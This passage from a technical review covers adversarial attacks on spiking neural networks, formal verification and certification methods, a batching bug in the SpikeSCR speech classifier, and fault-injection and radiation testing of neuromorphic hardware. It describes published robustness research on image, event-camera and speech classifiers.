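Jiang, Jiang and colleagues use a related penalty to reduce the share of membrane potentials that fall where the surrogate curve is above zero. With adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network kept 33.4% accuracy against seven steps of PGD, compared with 29.5% for the best earlier defence they tested and 27.7% for a method that blocks spikes at random. Seven steps are too few to trust this ranking. The penalty is also tied to one particular surrogate curve, so an attacker who uses a wider one may recover usable gradients.

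They argue that the gain is real because their network also resisted adversarial examples made on a separate, undefended spiking network and coped better with random noise. Both results are useful signs, but neither replaces a test with a strong direct attack. Random noise isn't designed to cause errors, and adversarial examples made for another network are usually weaker than those made for the target.

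The adaptive attack of Wang, Zhao and colleagues would be a natural test for all these methods, because it widens the curve for exactly the neurons that a defence has pushed away from the threshold. Their published tests cover only adversarial training, RAT, sparse gradients and TRADES, not the two threshold-based penalties, random firing or networks made sparse by removing connections. Until someone tests these remaining defences against the attack, developers should treat their reported gains as provisional.

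### Attacks that add, remove or move events

Event-camera data need different attacks. Many systems sort the events into time bins and record only whether each pixel reported anything in a bin, so a value can be 0 or 1 but not 0.03. Lun and colleagues use the slopes only to shortlist pixels, flip each candidate to measure its effect on the network's error, and then undo any unnecessary flips. On CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event recordings of CIFAR-10 photographs, this fooled the network on 82% of the recordings by changing fewer than 800 of 327,680 values, or 0.24%.

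A monitor that counts events might notice additions and deletions. *Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that keeps every count the same and only moves existing events to other time bins. Each event stays at its pixel and keeps its sign, and two events may not share a pixel and bin. The attack gives each event a probability for every bin it could move to and follows the gradients of the resulting average, but at every step the network receives a valid recording made from the most probable moves. Without these valid recordings, one of the attack's success rates dropped from 98.5% to 84.3%, so here too a poorly designed attack would have made the network look safer.

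The table gives success rates on DVS128 Gesture recordings that one network had classified correctly. Each recording has ten time bins. The last column is for a version that stores how many events occurred in each bin instead of only whether any did.

| Limit on the attacker | Presence only | Event counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each event moves by at most one bin | 96.4% | 65.9% |
| All moves add up to at most 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 55.0% |
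| At most 4,000 events move | 98.9% | 67.4% |

In the presence-only version, an attack on 4,000 events, about 2.5% of the total, cuts accuracy from 95.1% to about 1%. Using event counts makes the network harder to fool, probably because moving one of several events changes an input value less than moving the only one. But most neuromorphic chips accept only binary spikes, according to Lun and colleagues, so many devices can't use counts.

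Adversarial training did not solve the problem. A network trained against one-bin moves classified only 22.9% of clean recordings correctly. Another, trained against attacks with a limit on total movement, classified 48.3% of clean recordings correctly and 6.3% when the attacker could move 4,000 events.

Timing noise in real sensors is unlikely to make the attack realistic with these bins, although Yu and colleagues argue that it does. If a recording lasts two seconds, each of its ten bins covers 200 milliseconds, while an event camera is accurate to microseconds. Ordinary jitter could move only events close to the edge of a bin into another bin. A real attacker would more likely need access to the data between the camera and the network, and an operator can guard that connection. The drone intruder at the power station can't edit events and would have to change the aircraft's shape or movement,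 which none of these experiments tested.

### Comparison with conventional networks

An attack using 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually a weaker test of a spiking network than of a conventional one, because the attacker can only approximate the spiking network's gradient. Scoring a few points higher under this attack is therefore not evidence that a spiking network is naturally more robust.

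These strong evaluations offer little direct comparison between spiking and conventional networks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attacked only spiking networks. Xu and colleagues report that their spiking networks trained on mild adversarial examples were less robust than conventional networks with the same training, based on published results. On CIFAR-100, the best attack made the spiking network misclassify 90.6% of the images it had classified correctly, leaving an accuracy of about 4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that a training method made for conventional networks does not fully suit spiking ones. But the comparison spans different papers and network designs, so it can't settle which type is more robust.

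The absolute figures matter more to a buyer. At the usual limit of 8 levels, good attacks fool undefended spiking networks on more than 90% of images. These networks therefore still need a defence, even though spiking may give them a small advantage.

### What a credible robustness report contains

An attack can only show that a network fails. If it finds no failure, a stronger attack still might, and ruling that out takes a proof or an exhaustive search. The value of attack results therefore depends on how thorough the attacks were, and a report should give enough detail for the reader to judge this.

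- It defines the attacker, including what they know, what they can change and by how much. For event data it gives separate limits for added, removed and moved events.
- It gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same inputs, and explains how it counts successes. It also gives the number of inputs. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 10%, the margin of error is about 2 points, but with 100 recordings and an accuracy of 50% it is about 10.
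- It covers several surrogates, among them the one from training and one that adapts to each neuron. An input counts as withstood only if every attack on it failed.
- It plots accuracy against the number of steps until the curve is flat. Seven steps are too few, and even 100 may not be enough. On a large graphics processor, 100 steps of the adaptive attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images would take about ten minutes, so cost is a poor excuse.
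- If the network fires or codes its inputs at random, the attack averages the slopes over many runs, and the report shows that more runs would not change the result.
- It looks for signs of hidden gradients. PGD should succeed more often than a single step, and accuracy should fall to zero once the permitted change is large enough to erase the image. At least one attack should work without slopes.
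- Any claim to be more robust than a conventional network rests on one with the same layers, training data and clean accuracy, attacked until its own curve is flat.
- For a finished product, the testers replay the altered inputs on the chip itself, because rounding can change which neurons fire.

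## Proving or exhaustively checking behaviour near a given input

When an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a particular input, because it is a proof that no permitted change to that input alters the network's answer.

A certificate guarantees that the network's answer for one input stays the same under one set of changes, even if that answer is wrong. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This share can be low because the network is fragile or because the method is too crude to prove that a stable answer is stable.

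### Passing bounds through the neurons

The proofs that need the least computation use ranges instead of single numbers. Interval bound propagation starts from the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates the lowest and highest value of every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the prediction. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes bound propagation as a key ingredient of the best verification methods for conventional networks.

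Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to spiking networks in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*. Their version, S-IBP, also carries the ranges from one time step to the next, which makes them much wider. Suppose an attacker can set the constant input of the example neuron (decay 0.5, threshold 1) anywhere from 0.55 to 0.6.

| Time step | Lowest potential | Highest potential | Spike |
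|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | No |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.9 | No |
| 3 | 0.9625 | 1.05 | Possible |
| 4 to 8 | 0.55 | 1.1 | Possible |

At step 3 the neuron may fire and reset to 0, or not fire and keep a potential just below 1. S-IBP has to allow for every value in between, so after the decay it carries over a range from 0 to 0.5. From then on its bounds allow a spike at every step, so they permit anywhere from zero to six spikes in eight steps. The real neuron fires exactly twice for every constant input in the input range.

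S-CROWN, the tighter method, works backwards from the output and encloses the firing rule between two straight lines. Suppose the potential lies between l and u, with the threshold θ in between and closer to l. The lines are then:

(potential − θ) / (u − θ) ≤ spike ≤ 1

If the threshold is closer to u, S-CROWN uses a lower line at 0 and a sloping upper line. Because every bound is a straight line, the method can bound the final score by a linear function of the original input. It therefore accounts for the same input driving many neurons, which interval bounds do not.

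Liang and colleagues used these bounds to train networks, by raising the lowest possible score of the correct class. Their largest network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and their data were small images of digits and clothes, plus event recordings of digits. Each round of training took 2.6, 7.7 and 12.9 times as long as ordinary training when the bounds covered one, three and five time steps. More steps also loosened the bounds, so they chose three, although the network runs for ten.

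After this training, a gradient attack caused errors on 13.0% of 300 MNIST images, compared with 50.7% for the original network. The error rate on clean images rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. The improvement under attack was measured only by running an attack, so it has the weaknesses of such tests.

The guarantee is narrow. For event data, the bounds cover changes only at positions the program picks at random, while a real attacker would choose others. For ordinary images, the network receives randomly sampled spikes, so any spike pattern can occur. Liang and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee robustness in either case. A bound for an attacker who chooses freely is possible in principle, because changing k spikes in one time step cannot shift a neuron's input by more than the sum of its k largest absolute weights, but this bound would probably be very loose.

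### Certificates from random input coding

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024) used the randomness of a rate code to prove that small enough input changes cannot alter a network's majority answer. Suppose the network runs for one time step, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising one pixel's brightness by 0.1 changes its spike in at most 10% of runs, so it changes the answer in at most 10% of runs. If the network answered "cat" in 95% of runs before the change, it still does so in at least 85% afterward. "Cat" remains the majority answer under any set of brightness changes that adds up to less than 0.45.

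For T time steps, with p for a cautious estimate of the leading answer's share, they prove that the majority answer is safe against any total change in brightness below this radius:

radius = (p − 0.5) / (T · 3^(T−1))

| Time steps | Divisor | Radius for p = 0.95, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 115 |
| 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 4 | 108 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 17,496 | 0.007 |

With four steps, the certificate covers a change of one grey level in a single colour value. The usual limit of 8 levels per value lets an attacker change a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 24,576 levels in total.

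Most of this shrinkage comes from a loose step in the proof, and Mukhoty and colleagues suggest that a tighter bound might help. A simple argument gives one. If a pixel's brightness changes by δ, each of its T spikes changes with probability at most δ, so the chance that any of them changes is at most T · δ. The divisor can therefore be T alone. With four steps, this raises the radius from 1 grey level to 28, which is still far below the change an attacker is normally allowed.

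To certify an image, the procedure runs the network 10 times to pick the most common answer, then 100 more times to estimate how often that answer appears. It abstains if a cautious estimate of that share is below 50%. A certificate has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. Certification takes 440 time steps per image, compared with four for an ordinary answer. The largest network was a 34-layer SEW-ResNet, far larger than any network certified by the other methods in this section. It was used on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes.

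| Images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy for one grey level |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.7% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.2% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | 64.2% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.3% | 18.5% |

The last column counts only images for which all 100 runs agreed, because even 99 agreeing runs give a cautious estimate below 95%. With the divisor T, the same percentages would hold for 28 grey levels. In either case, the proof applies to the majority answer over all random codes, so a device that runs the network once per image can still give a different answer.

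### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Methods based on bounds or random votes can fail to certify an input that is robust. A solver avoids this by searching until it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists, but the search can take impractically long.

Time steps are a large part of the difficulty because each one multiplies the number of possible inputs. An input neuron that may fire at any of four steps has 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. Ten such neurons have 2⁵⁰ patterns over five steps, about a thousand trillion, and 2¹⁰⁰ over ten steps. Limiting the changes an attacker can make reduces these numbers. So does a timing code, in which each input neuron fires exactly once and the attacker can only move that spike. The table shows the number of possible changed inputs for ten neurons.

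| Attacker's limit | 5 time steps | 10 time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove up to two spikes (rate code) | 1,275 | 5,050 |
| Move spikes by up to two steps in total (timing code) | At most 220 | At most 220 |

The solver also has to account for whether each hidden neuron fires at each time step. With twenty hidden neurons and five steps, there are 100 binary unknowns.

Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, translated a rate-coded network into logical constraints for the solver Z3 and demonstrated it on MNIST and on Iris, a small table of flower measurements. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, did the same for a timing code and neurons without a leak. Their constraints state that:

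- each potential is the sum of the weights from neurons that have already fired
- a neuron's spike time follows from the first step at which its potential reaches the threshold
- the input spikes move by no more than the permitted total
- some other class fires at least as early as the predicted one.

If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these, they form an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the input is robust.

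Seong and colleagues ran both versions on 14 MNIST images, using networks with 20 hidden neurons and five time steps, and allowed one change. They also tried a direct search, which runs the network on every permitted input.

| Method | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unfinished | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate code, solver | 0 | 12 | 2 | None completed |
| Timing code, solver | 12 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 hours |
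| Timing code, direct search | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.17 seconds |

The rate-code solver took about 13 hours per counterexample and had not finished the other two images after almost three days. The direct search is fast because an image of 784 pixels allows at most 1,568 one-step moves. Running the network on each one immediately gives the hidden spikes, whereas the solver may spend hours on combinations of hidden spikes that no permitted input can cause.

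The direct search scaled to 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, taking about 5 seconds per image. Raising the limit from one step to two increased the number of inputs to as many as 1.2 million and the time to 29 minutes. At that speed, a limit of three steps would take more than ten days. The published pseudocode generates only moves that add up to exactly the limit, so checking a limit of two steps requires a separate run for single steps.

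In these tests, a move of one step corresponds to a quarter of the brightness range with five time steps, but to a single grey level with 256 time steps. All 14 images were robust at 256 steps, but the change they withstood was much smaller.

*Modeling and Verification of Sigma Delta Neural Networks using Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Das, Banerjee and Mohalik, 2025) applies solvers to a related kind of network whose neurons send only changes in their values.

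### Verifying controllers

A controller outputs a quantity such as a force or an acceleration, so the aim is usually to prove that the output stays within safe limits. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) checked five spiking controllers converted from conventional networks. They treated the range of outputs each conventional controller can produce as safe, and checked whether the spiking version could ever produce an output outside that range.

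The neurons in these controllers can send spikes of different whole-number sizes. The solver, Gurobi, represents each size A with an integer variable that satisfies A ≤ x < A + 1, where x is the neuron's potential divided by its threshold, or zero if the potential is negative. The program first raises the number of time steps until the spiking outputs are close to the conventional ones on sample data. It then tries 500 random inputs and calls the solver for a proof only if none of them violates the range.

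| Controller | Time steps | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 10 | Stays in range | 0.07 seconds |
| Double pendulum | 6 | Stays in range | 3.7 seconds |
| Single pendulum | 4 | Leaves range | 0.2 seconds |
| Single pendulum | 20 | Leaves range | 2.8 hours |
| Cruise control, three hidden layers | 5 | Leaves range | 2.2 hours |
| Cruise control, five hidden layers | 5 | Leaves range | 4.3 hours |

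Testing the random inputs revealed every violation in the table within moments. Calculating how far the outputs could deviate took hours, and again took much longer with more time steps.

A small average error did not ensure safety. For the single pendulum, the mean squared error fell from 0.041 with four steps to 0.001 with 20, but the output could still reach −0.510 when the safe limit was −0.543. A developer who converts a verified conventional controller therefore can't assume that the proof applies to the converted version.

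All these results cover a single control step, so they do not show that the pendulum stays upright or that the car keeps its distance. Leaving the range is not necessarily dangerous, since the range only describes what the conventional controller would do. *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* (2023) models spiking controllers, including one for following another car, as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Gupta and colleagues judge that this approach scales poorly.

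Conventional controllers have more mature verification tools. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to bound the next state of a controlled system for a whole range of current states. The verifier tightens its bounds until it reaches a time limit, which is 360 seconds by default.

### Networks that fire at random

If neurons fire at random, a yes-or-no proof is often impossible, but a model checker can calculate the probability of an event, such as an alarm neuron eventually firing. It lists every state the network can reach, with the probability of each transition. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) does this for one neuron and two small circuits. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc, 2026) presents CogSpike,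 a program that simulates such networks and translates them for the model checker PRISM.

The table gives the number of reachable states for neurons connected in a chain. A rest period makes a neuron less likely or unable to fire just after a spike.

| Neurons in the chain | With rest periods | Without rest periods | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
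| 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |

Memory limits these checks before time does. Zandian Jazi and colleagues estimate that, with 2 gigabytes of memory, PRISM can handle a chain of four neurons with rest periods, or eight if CogSpike first rounds the weights. CogSpike converts weights between −100 and 100 to whole numbers from −3 to 3. It also scales the threshold to match and rounds it up.

Rounding a neuron's weights and threshold can change whether it fires. A weight of 80 becomes 2, but a threshold of 80 becomes 3, so an input that should trigger the neuron no longer does. Two weights of 50 become 2 each and together reach the rounded threshold of 4, so the neuron fires even though the original sum of 100 is below the original threshold of 120. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements in a single step occur only near the threshold. For a neuron with two inputs, they occur only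 between 33 units below the threshold and 67 above it. They also prove that a rounded neuron below its threshold stays silent forever once its input stops.

These sizes suit the study of small biological circuits. The power station's drone detector is far beyond them.

### A census of small timing changes

Seong and colleagues' direct search stops at the first counterexample. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) continued past counterexamples and recorded every outcome. Dikmen tested a network with 3.3 million parameters that follows the published SpikeSCR design and recognises 35 spoken commands. A model of the inner ear turns sound into events, and the program counts these in 5-millisecond bins for each of 140 channel groups to produce the network's input.

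Each permitted change moves one event to the previous or next bin and keeps it in the same group of channels. For 100 recordings, two or three per command, this gave 725,070 altered inputs.

| Effect on the answer | Altered inputs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 699,250 |
| Right to wrong | 5,157 |
| Wrong to right | 9,031 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 11,632 |

Accuracy rose from 84.00% on the unaltered recordings to an expected 84.54% after one random timing move per recording, because corrections outnumbered new errors. Average accuracy alone does not show that a single move could cause errors on 13 of the 84 correctly classified recordings. Five of those 13 accounted for 93% of all the harmful moves.

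For the other 71 correct recordings, the census amounts to a proof because it tested every permitted change. However, the set of changes is small and does not imitate sensor noise, which might move many events across a bin boundary at once, or none. With only 84 recordings, the true share of breakable ones could be anywhere from about 9% to 25%.

The complete record can be used to measure what less exhaustive searches miss. Dikmen compared several such searches, each limited to a fixed number of altered inputs across the 84 recordings. The figures for random choices are expected values.

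| Search | Breakable recordings found with 8,400 tries | With 84,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves in all recordings | 7.6 of 13 | 10.3 |
| Random moves in the 21 least certain recordings | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| Moves ranked by surrogate gradient | 7 | 11 |
| Gradient ranking that considers all rival classes and their scores | 8 | 11 |

One recording had a single harmful move among 6,941. A hundred random tries would have a 1.4% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take about 6,600 tries. A search concentrated on uncertain answers missed it because the recording was only the 44th least certain of the 84. The simple gradient ranking placed this move at position 781, but it placed the first harmful moves of two other recordings at positions 4,509 and 5,612. With this ranking, finding all 13 recordings that had a harmful move would have taken 73% as many tries as checking every move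 in all 84. These rankings use the gradient only once, at the unaltered input, so they don't measure how well an iterative attack such as Yu and colleagues' retiming attack would do.

Dikmen also ran a census on two copies of a simpler spiking network that differed only in their random starting point. Their validation accuracies were 72.3% and 72.5%, but the second copy had 5.2 times as many moves that changed the answer. Four recordings accounted for that gap. The second copy still had more recordings that were correct and withstood every move (70 against 67), so which copy looks more robust depends on whether one counts moves or recordings.

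Activity inside the main network was a poor predictor of whether an altered input would change the answer. Among altered inputs that left the answer unchanged, 88% still changed the output of the last block before the classifier. When that output changed, the size of the change was almost unrelated to how far the correct answer's lead moved. Replacing the activity of one attention or convolution branch with that from the unaltered recording restored the right answer in an average of 79% to 93% of harmful cases per recording, depending on the branch. This requires the unaltered recording, so it helps with diagnosis but cannot serve as a defence.

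### When the order of a batch changes the answer

Programs usually process recordings in batches, and the label for one recording should not depend on the others in its batch. In the SpikeSCR code that Dikmen used, however, reversing the order of recordings within batches of up to 256 changed 531 of 9,981 labels (5.3%). Accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 85.9%, because most of the changes offset each other or replaced one wrong label with another.

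The cause was a mistake in how the program arranged data in memory. Suppose recordings A and B have two time steps each, stored in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. One part of the network needs the values grouped by time step, in the order A1, B1, A2, B2. The program relabelled the stored values without rearranging them, so it treated A1 and A2 as the first step and B1 and B2 as the second. One neuron then received A1 followed by B1, and its membrane potential carried over from one person's speech to another's.

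In a spiking network, the order of the values affects the result. Relabelling them at that point would have been harmless with a conventional activation function, which has no memory, if the program reversed the relabelling afterwards.

The faulty step occurred in both the query and key branches of the network's attention mechanism. Dikmen rearranged the data in both branches so that each recording kept its own sequence. Reversing the batch then left every score identical to the last bit, and accuracy was 86.05% in either order. The labels also matched those from processing recordings one at a time, with the same padding, in 9,980 of 9,981 cases. Fixing only one branch did not remove the problem.

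The repair stops recordings from mixing but doesn't change the order of values within each recording. Correcting the order too would produce a network that the weights were never trained for, and Dikmen did not test it. Padding recordings with empty bins to make them equally long is a separate problem. It changed 344 labels, and most of those changes remained when Dikmen ignored the output from the added bins.

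The choice of processor mattered much less than batching. Processing recordings one at a time on a CPU instead of a GPU changed two of the 9,981 labels, whereas batching them on the same GPU changed 619. Dikmen also repeated on the CPU all 25,820 moves that had changed an answer. The two processors agreed on 99.9% of these moves, and the same 13 recordings were breakable on both. Dikmen did not repeat the 699,250 moves that had left the answer unchanged, so the proof for the other 71 recordings holds only for the GPU.

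### Certifying the network that runs

A certificate applies only to a particular calculation, and seemingly minor technical changes can alter that calculation. Dikmen's census processed recordings one at a time. Two of the 13 breakable recordings were already misclassified when processed in batches of 256, so the count of 13 does not apply to a product that uses batches. Bounds over three time steps do not apply to a network that runs for ten, and a probability calculated with rounded weights applies only to the rounded network.

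The number format can change when a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron without a leak has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.1 at every step. In exact arithmetic, which solvers such as Z3 use, it fires at step 10. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, ten additions of 0.1 give 0.9999999999999999, so it fires at step 11. In 32-bit, the sum is slightly above 1, so it fires at step 10.

The developer should therefore fix the weights, number format, number of time steps, input coding, padding and batch size before the check, and run the check on the same code as the product. A quick test for faults like the one in SpikeSCR is to process the same inputs singly, in a batch and in reverse order, and compare every label instead of average accuracy. An exact match is easier with chips that calculate with whole numbers, because a solver can reproduce their rounding and overflow if the chip has no physical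 faults.

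## Testing for hardware faults and chip-to-chip variation

A proof about a network no longer holds once a defect in the chip changes the network's calculations. Manufacturing leaves defects and small differences between copies of a chip, circuits wear out, and particles from cosmic rays flip bits in memory. Attackers can also cause faults, for example with a laser, as Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues describe in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026).

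### What a fault does to a neuron or a weight

Engineers usually classify faults by their effect on a neuron or a weight, rather than by the circuit defect that caused them. The table shows what common faults would do to the example neuron (decay 0.5, threshold 1) with a constant input of 0.6.

| Fault | What changes | Spikes in eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2 |
| Dead neuron | It never fires | 0 |
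| Saturated neuron | It fires at every step, even without input | 8 |
| Raised threshold | 1.2 instead of 1 | 0 |
| Lowered threshold | 0.8 instead of 1 | 4 |
| Faster leak | Decay of 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 0 |
| Lost leak | The potential no longer decays | 4 |
| Lost reset | The potential stays high after a spike | 6 |

A stuck neuron sends the same value at every step. The extreme cases are dead neurons, which always send 0, and saturated neurons, which always send 1. According to *RescueSNN* (2023), a neuron can go dead because its circuit can no longer raise the membrane potential or can no longer emit a spike.

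A modest drift can do as much damage as a complete failure. If the threshold rises by 20% to 1.2, an input of 0.6 can never push the potential high enough, so the neuron goes silent. The same drift has no effect when the input is 0.9.

Weights can fail in similar ways. A dead weight is zero, which cuts the connection. A saturated weight has an extreme value, so one incoming spike can make the next neuron fire at once or keep it silent. In digital memory, a typical fault is a flipped bit, and its effect depends on the bit's position. For example, the 8-bit weight 12 is 00001100 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit, bit 0, gives 13, while flipping bit 6, which is worth 64, gives 76. In the usual signed format, bit 7 is worth −128, so flipping it gives −116 and the connection suppresses firing instead of encouraging it.

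A transient fault lasts for a limited time, while a permanent one, such as a worn-out transistor, affects every update. A particle strike on a stored weight lasts an instant, but the wrong value stays until something rewrites the memory. Rewriting does not fix a stuck memory cell, although a stuck cell can be harmless. For example, bit 6 of the weight 12 is 0, so a cell stuck at 0 in that position changes nothing.

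The membrane potential can also prolong a brief error. In the example neuron, an error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2 and then 0.1, unless it causes or prevents a spike first. Without a leak, the error would remain until the next reset.

### Running a fault-injection campaign

In a fault-injection campaign, testers insert faults into a network and measure the damage. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) presents a free program that does this for simulated spiking networks. A campaign has five steps.

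1. Choose faults that fit the hardware, such as bit flips for digital weight memory or drifting thresholds for analogue neurons.
2. Choose the sites. The program can test every neuron or weight in a layer, or a random sample.
3. Run the healthy network on the test set and record the spikes of every layer.
4. Insert a fault, or a group of faults, and run the test set again. The program starts at the first affected layer, using the recorded spikes as its input. It stops early if the output of the last affected layer matches the recording.
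5. Compare the accuracy with that of the healthy network. The fault is critical if the drop exceeds a chosen tolerance and harmless otherwise. Then remove the fault and insert the next one.

A random sample has to be large enough to include rare critical neurons. If 2% of the neurons in a large layer are critical, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including no critical ones. Sampling about 150 reduces that chance to 5%.

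Because drones are rare, a fault that makes the network miss every one barely lowers overall accuracy. The power station should therefore set separate tolerances for missed drones and false alarms.

Reusing recorded spikes, stopping early and processing inputs in batches cut computing time by about 85% in one test. Ignoring small differences from the recorded spikes can save more time, but it mislabelled some critical faults as harmless once the permitted difference reached one. In total, Spyrou and colleagues ran 189,956 experiments in about three and a half days.

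### Which faults are critical

The tests used two networks that count output spikes to choose a class. One recognises event recordings of handwritten digits (N-MNIST) with 97.8% accuracy, and the other recognises DVS128 gestures with 86.4% accuracy. The table summarises the effect of single-neuron faults.

| Fault | Digit network | Gesture network |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated output neuron | Accuracy falls to about 10% | Accuracy falls to about 9% |
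| Dead output neuron | Accuracy falls by about 10 points | One gesture is never recognised |
| Saturated neuron in the last hidden layer | Can be critical | Can be critical |
| Fault in a convolutional layer | No effect in the first two layers, and 2% of neurons critical in the third | Some critical neurons in the first layer |
| Drift in an output neuron | Harmless until the threshold or time constant falls to about 40% of its design value | Small changes in either lower accuracy |
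| Drift in a hidden neuron | Hardly any effect | Hardly any effect |

A saturated output neuron has the highest spike count for every input, so the network always gives the same answer. A dead output neuron only prevents the network from predicting that neuron's class, but in a detector with two output neurons, a dead "drone" neuron means the detector never raises an alarm.

The campaign also tested faults in the weights between the last hidden layer and the output. Few of these weights were critical when dead or saturated at a large negative value, and the loss was usually small. Large positive values did more damage because they made output neurons fire too easily. Bit flips did more damage in higher-order bits. The digit network had tolerated drifting neurons well, but many of its weights were critical even when only the lowest bit flipped.

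These results apply to single faults in software. *Reliability Analysis of a Spiking Neural Network Hardware Accelerator* reports tests on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, and also covers parts outside the neurons and weights. Pavanello, Vatajelu and colleagues (2023) review that work in *Neuromorphic hardware design and reliability from traditional CMOS to emerging technologies* and report that faults in signal routing were much more harmful than faults in weights or neurons. A routing fault can send spikes to the wrong neurons and so change the structure of the network, and tests that cover only neurons and weights miss such faults.

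### Do spiking networks tolerate faults as brains do?

Spyrou and colleagues attribute the fault tolerance of spiking networks to their similarity to the brain, which keeps working when individual cells die. Their results give this some support. When they inserted faults into a digit-recognition network before training, it still reached its normal accuracy with up to 100 faulty neurons and weights, though none of these were in the output layer.

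The comparison with the brain fails at the output, where a single neuron can determine every answer. It also fails because each brain cell does its own work, whereas one core of a neuromorphic chip updates many neurons with the same arithmetic unit, so one defect could disturb all of them. In *Migrate Computation, Not Data*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated chips, and each core of the most heavily loaded one updated 2,497 neurons. They also cite an earlier experiment in which faults in only 0.012% of a processor's computing elements halved a spiking network's accuracy.

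Conventional networks also tolerate many faults, because their neurons do overlapping work. Pavanello and colleagues report that the FPGA network behaved much like a conventional one, and that faults in the highest bits and the last layer did the most damage.

Many published results do not allow a fair comparison between spiking and conventional networks. For example, *Neuromorphic Computing for Embodied Intelligence in Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows fault-injection results for a conventional ResNet18 on photographs next to those for a four-layer spiking network on gestures.

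Pavanello and colleagues report a closer comparison, in which all networks classified MNIST digits using 100 hidden neurons and 8-bit weights. One in 10,000 weight bits was faulty, about 64 in each network. The last column shows the normal accuracy reduced by the largest relative loss.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Largest relative loss | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 98% | 20.0% | 78% |
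| Spiking, converted | 96% | 14.6% | 82% |
| Spiking, surrogate gradients | 97% | 9.3% | 88% |
| Spiking, local learning rule, faults added after training | 87% | 5.4% | 82% |
| Spiking, local learning rule, faults present during training | 87% | 3.1% | 84% |

The spiking networks did better here, but the figures are maximum losses, which depend heavily on the worst choice of bits. At a level the study labels 90%, the conventional network lost 4.4% and the spiking ones lost between 3.2% and 6.5%, so one spiking version did worse. This is weak evidence of an advantage on an easy task, and Pavanello and colleagues call for further comparisons.

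### Spiking hardware in a radiation beam

Radiation tests expose real hardware to faults that nobody selected in advance. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) put ODIN, an open-source spiking processor, on an FPGA and placed it in a neutron beam. The processor classified MNIST digits with about 82% accuracy. The team made three copies of the communication circuits to protect them, so that it could keep reading the results.

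Accuracy remained stable in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of the six runs that lasted about four hours. With so few runs, the true share of four-hour runs with such a drop could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

The stable short runs are limited evidence of robustness because the test used only ten of ODIN's neurons, so only 3.9% of the weight memory mattered. The beam flipped a relevant bit about three times an hour, or once per short run. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that the abrupt drops involved faults outside the weight memory, which their bit-flip simulation does not include.

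The test also gives a figure that operators can use elsewhere. The cross-section is the number of bit flips divided by the number of neutrons that hit each square centimetre:

cross-section = 492 / (1.18 · 10¹¹) = 4.17 · 10⁻⁹ cm²

Multiplying it by the neutron rate at another location gives the expected rate of flips there. At 1,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, for example, this memory would have one flip in about 27 years, and a chip with a hundred times as much of the same memory would have one about every 100 days. The calculation assumes neutrons with similar energies and does not cover the unexplained drops.

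Measuring accuracy alone can miss radiation damage. *The Impact of Proton-Induced Single Events on Image Classification* reports that proton strikes on IBM's TrueNorth chip changed the balance between false positives and false negatives without changing overall accuracy. For a drone detector, that could mean fewer false alarms but more missed drones.

### Variation in analogue and memristive chips

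Digital chips of the same design do the same arithmetic unless something breaks. In analogue chips, small differences between transistors, called device mismatch, give every neuron a slightly different threshold and leak.

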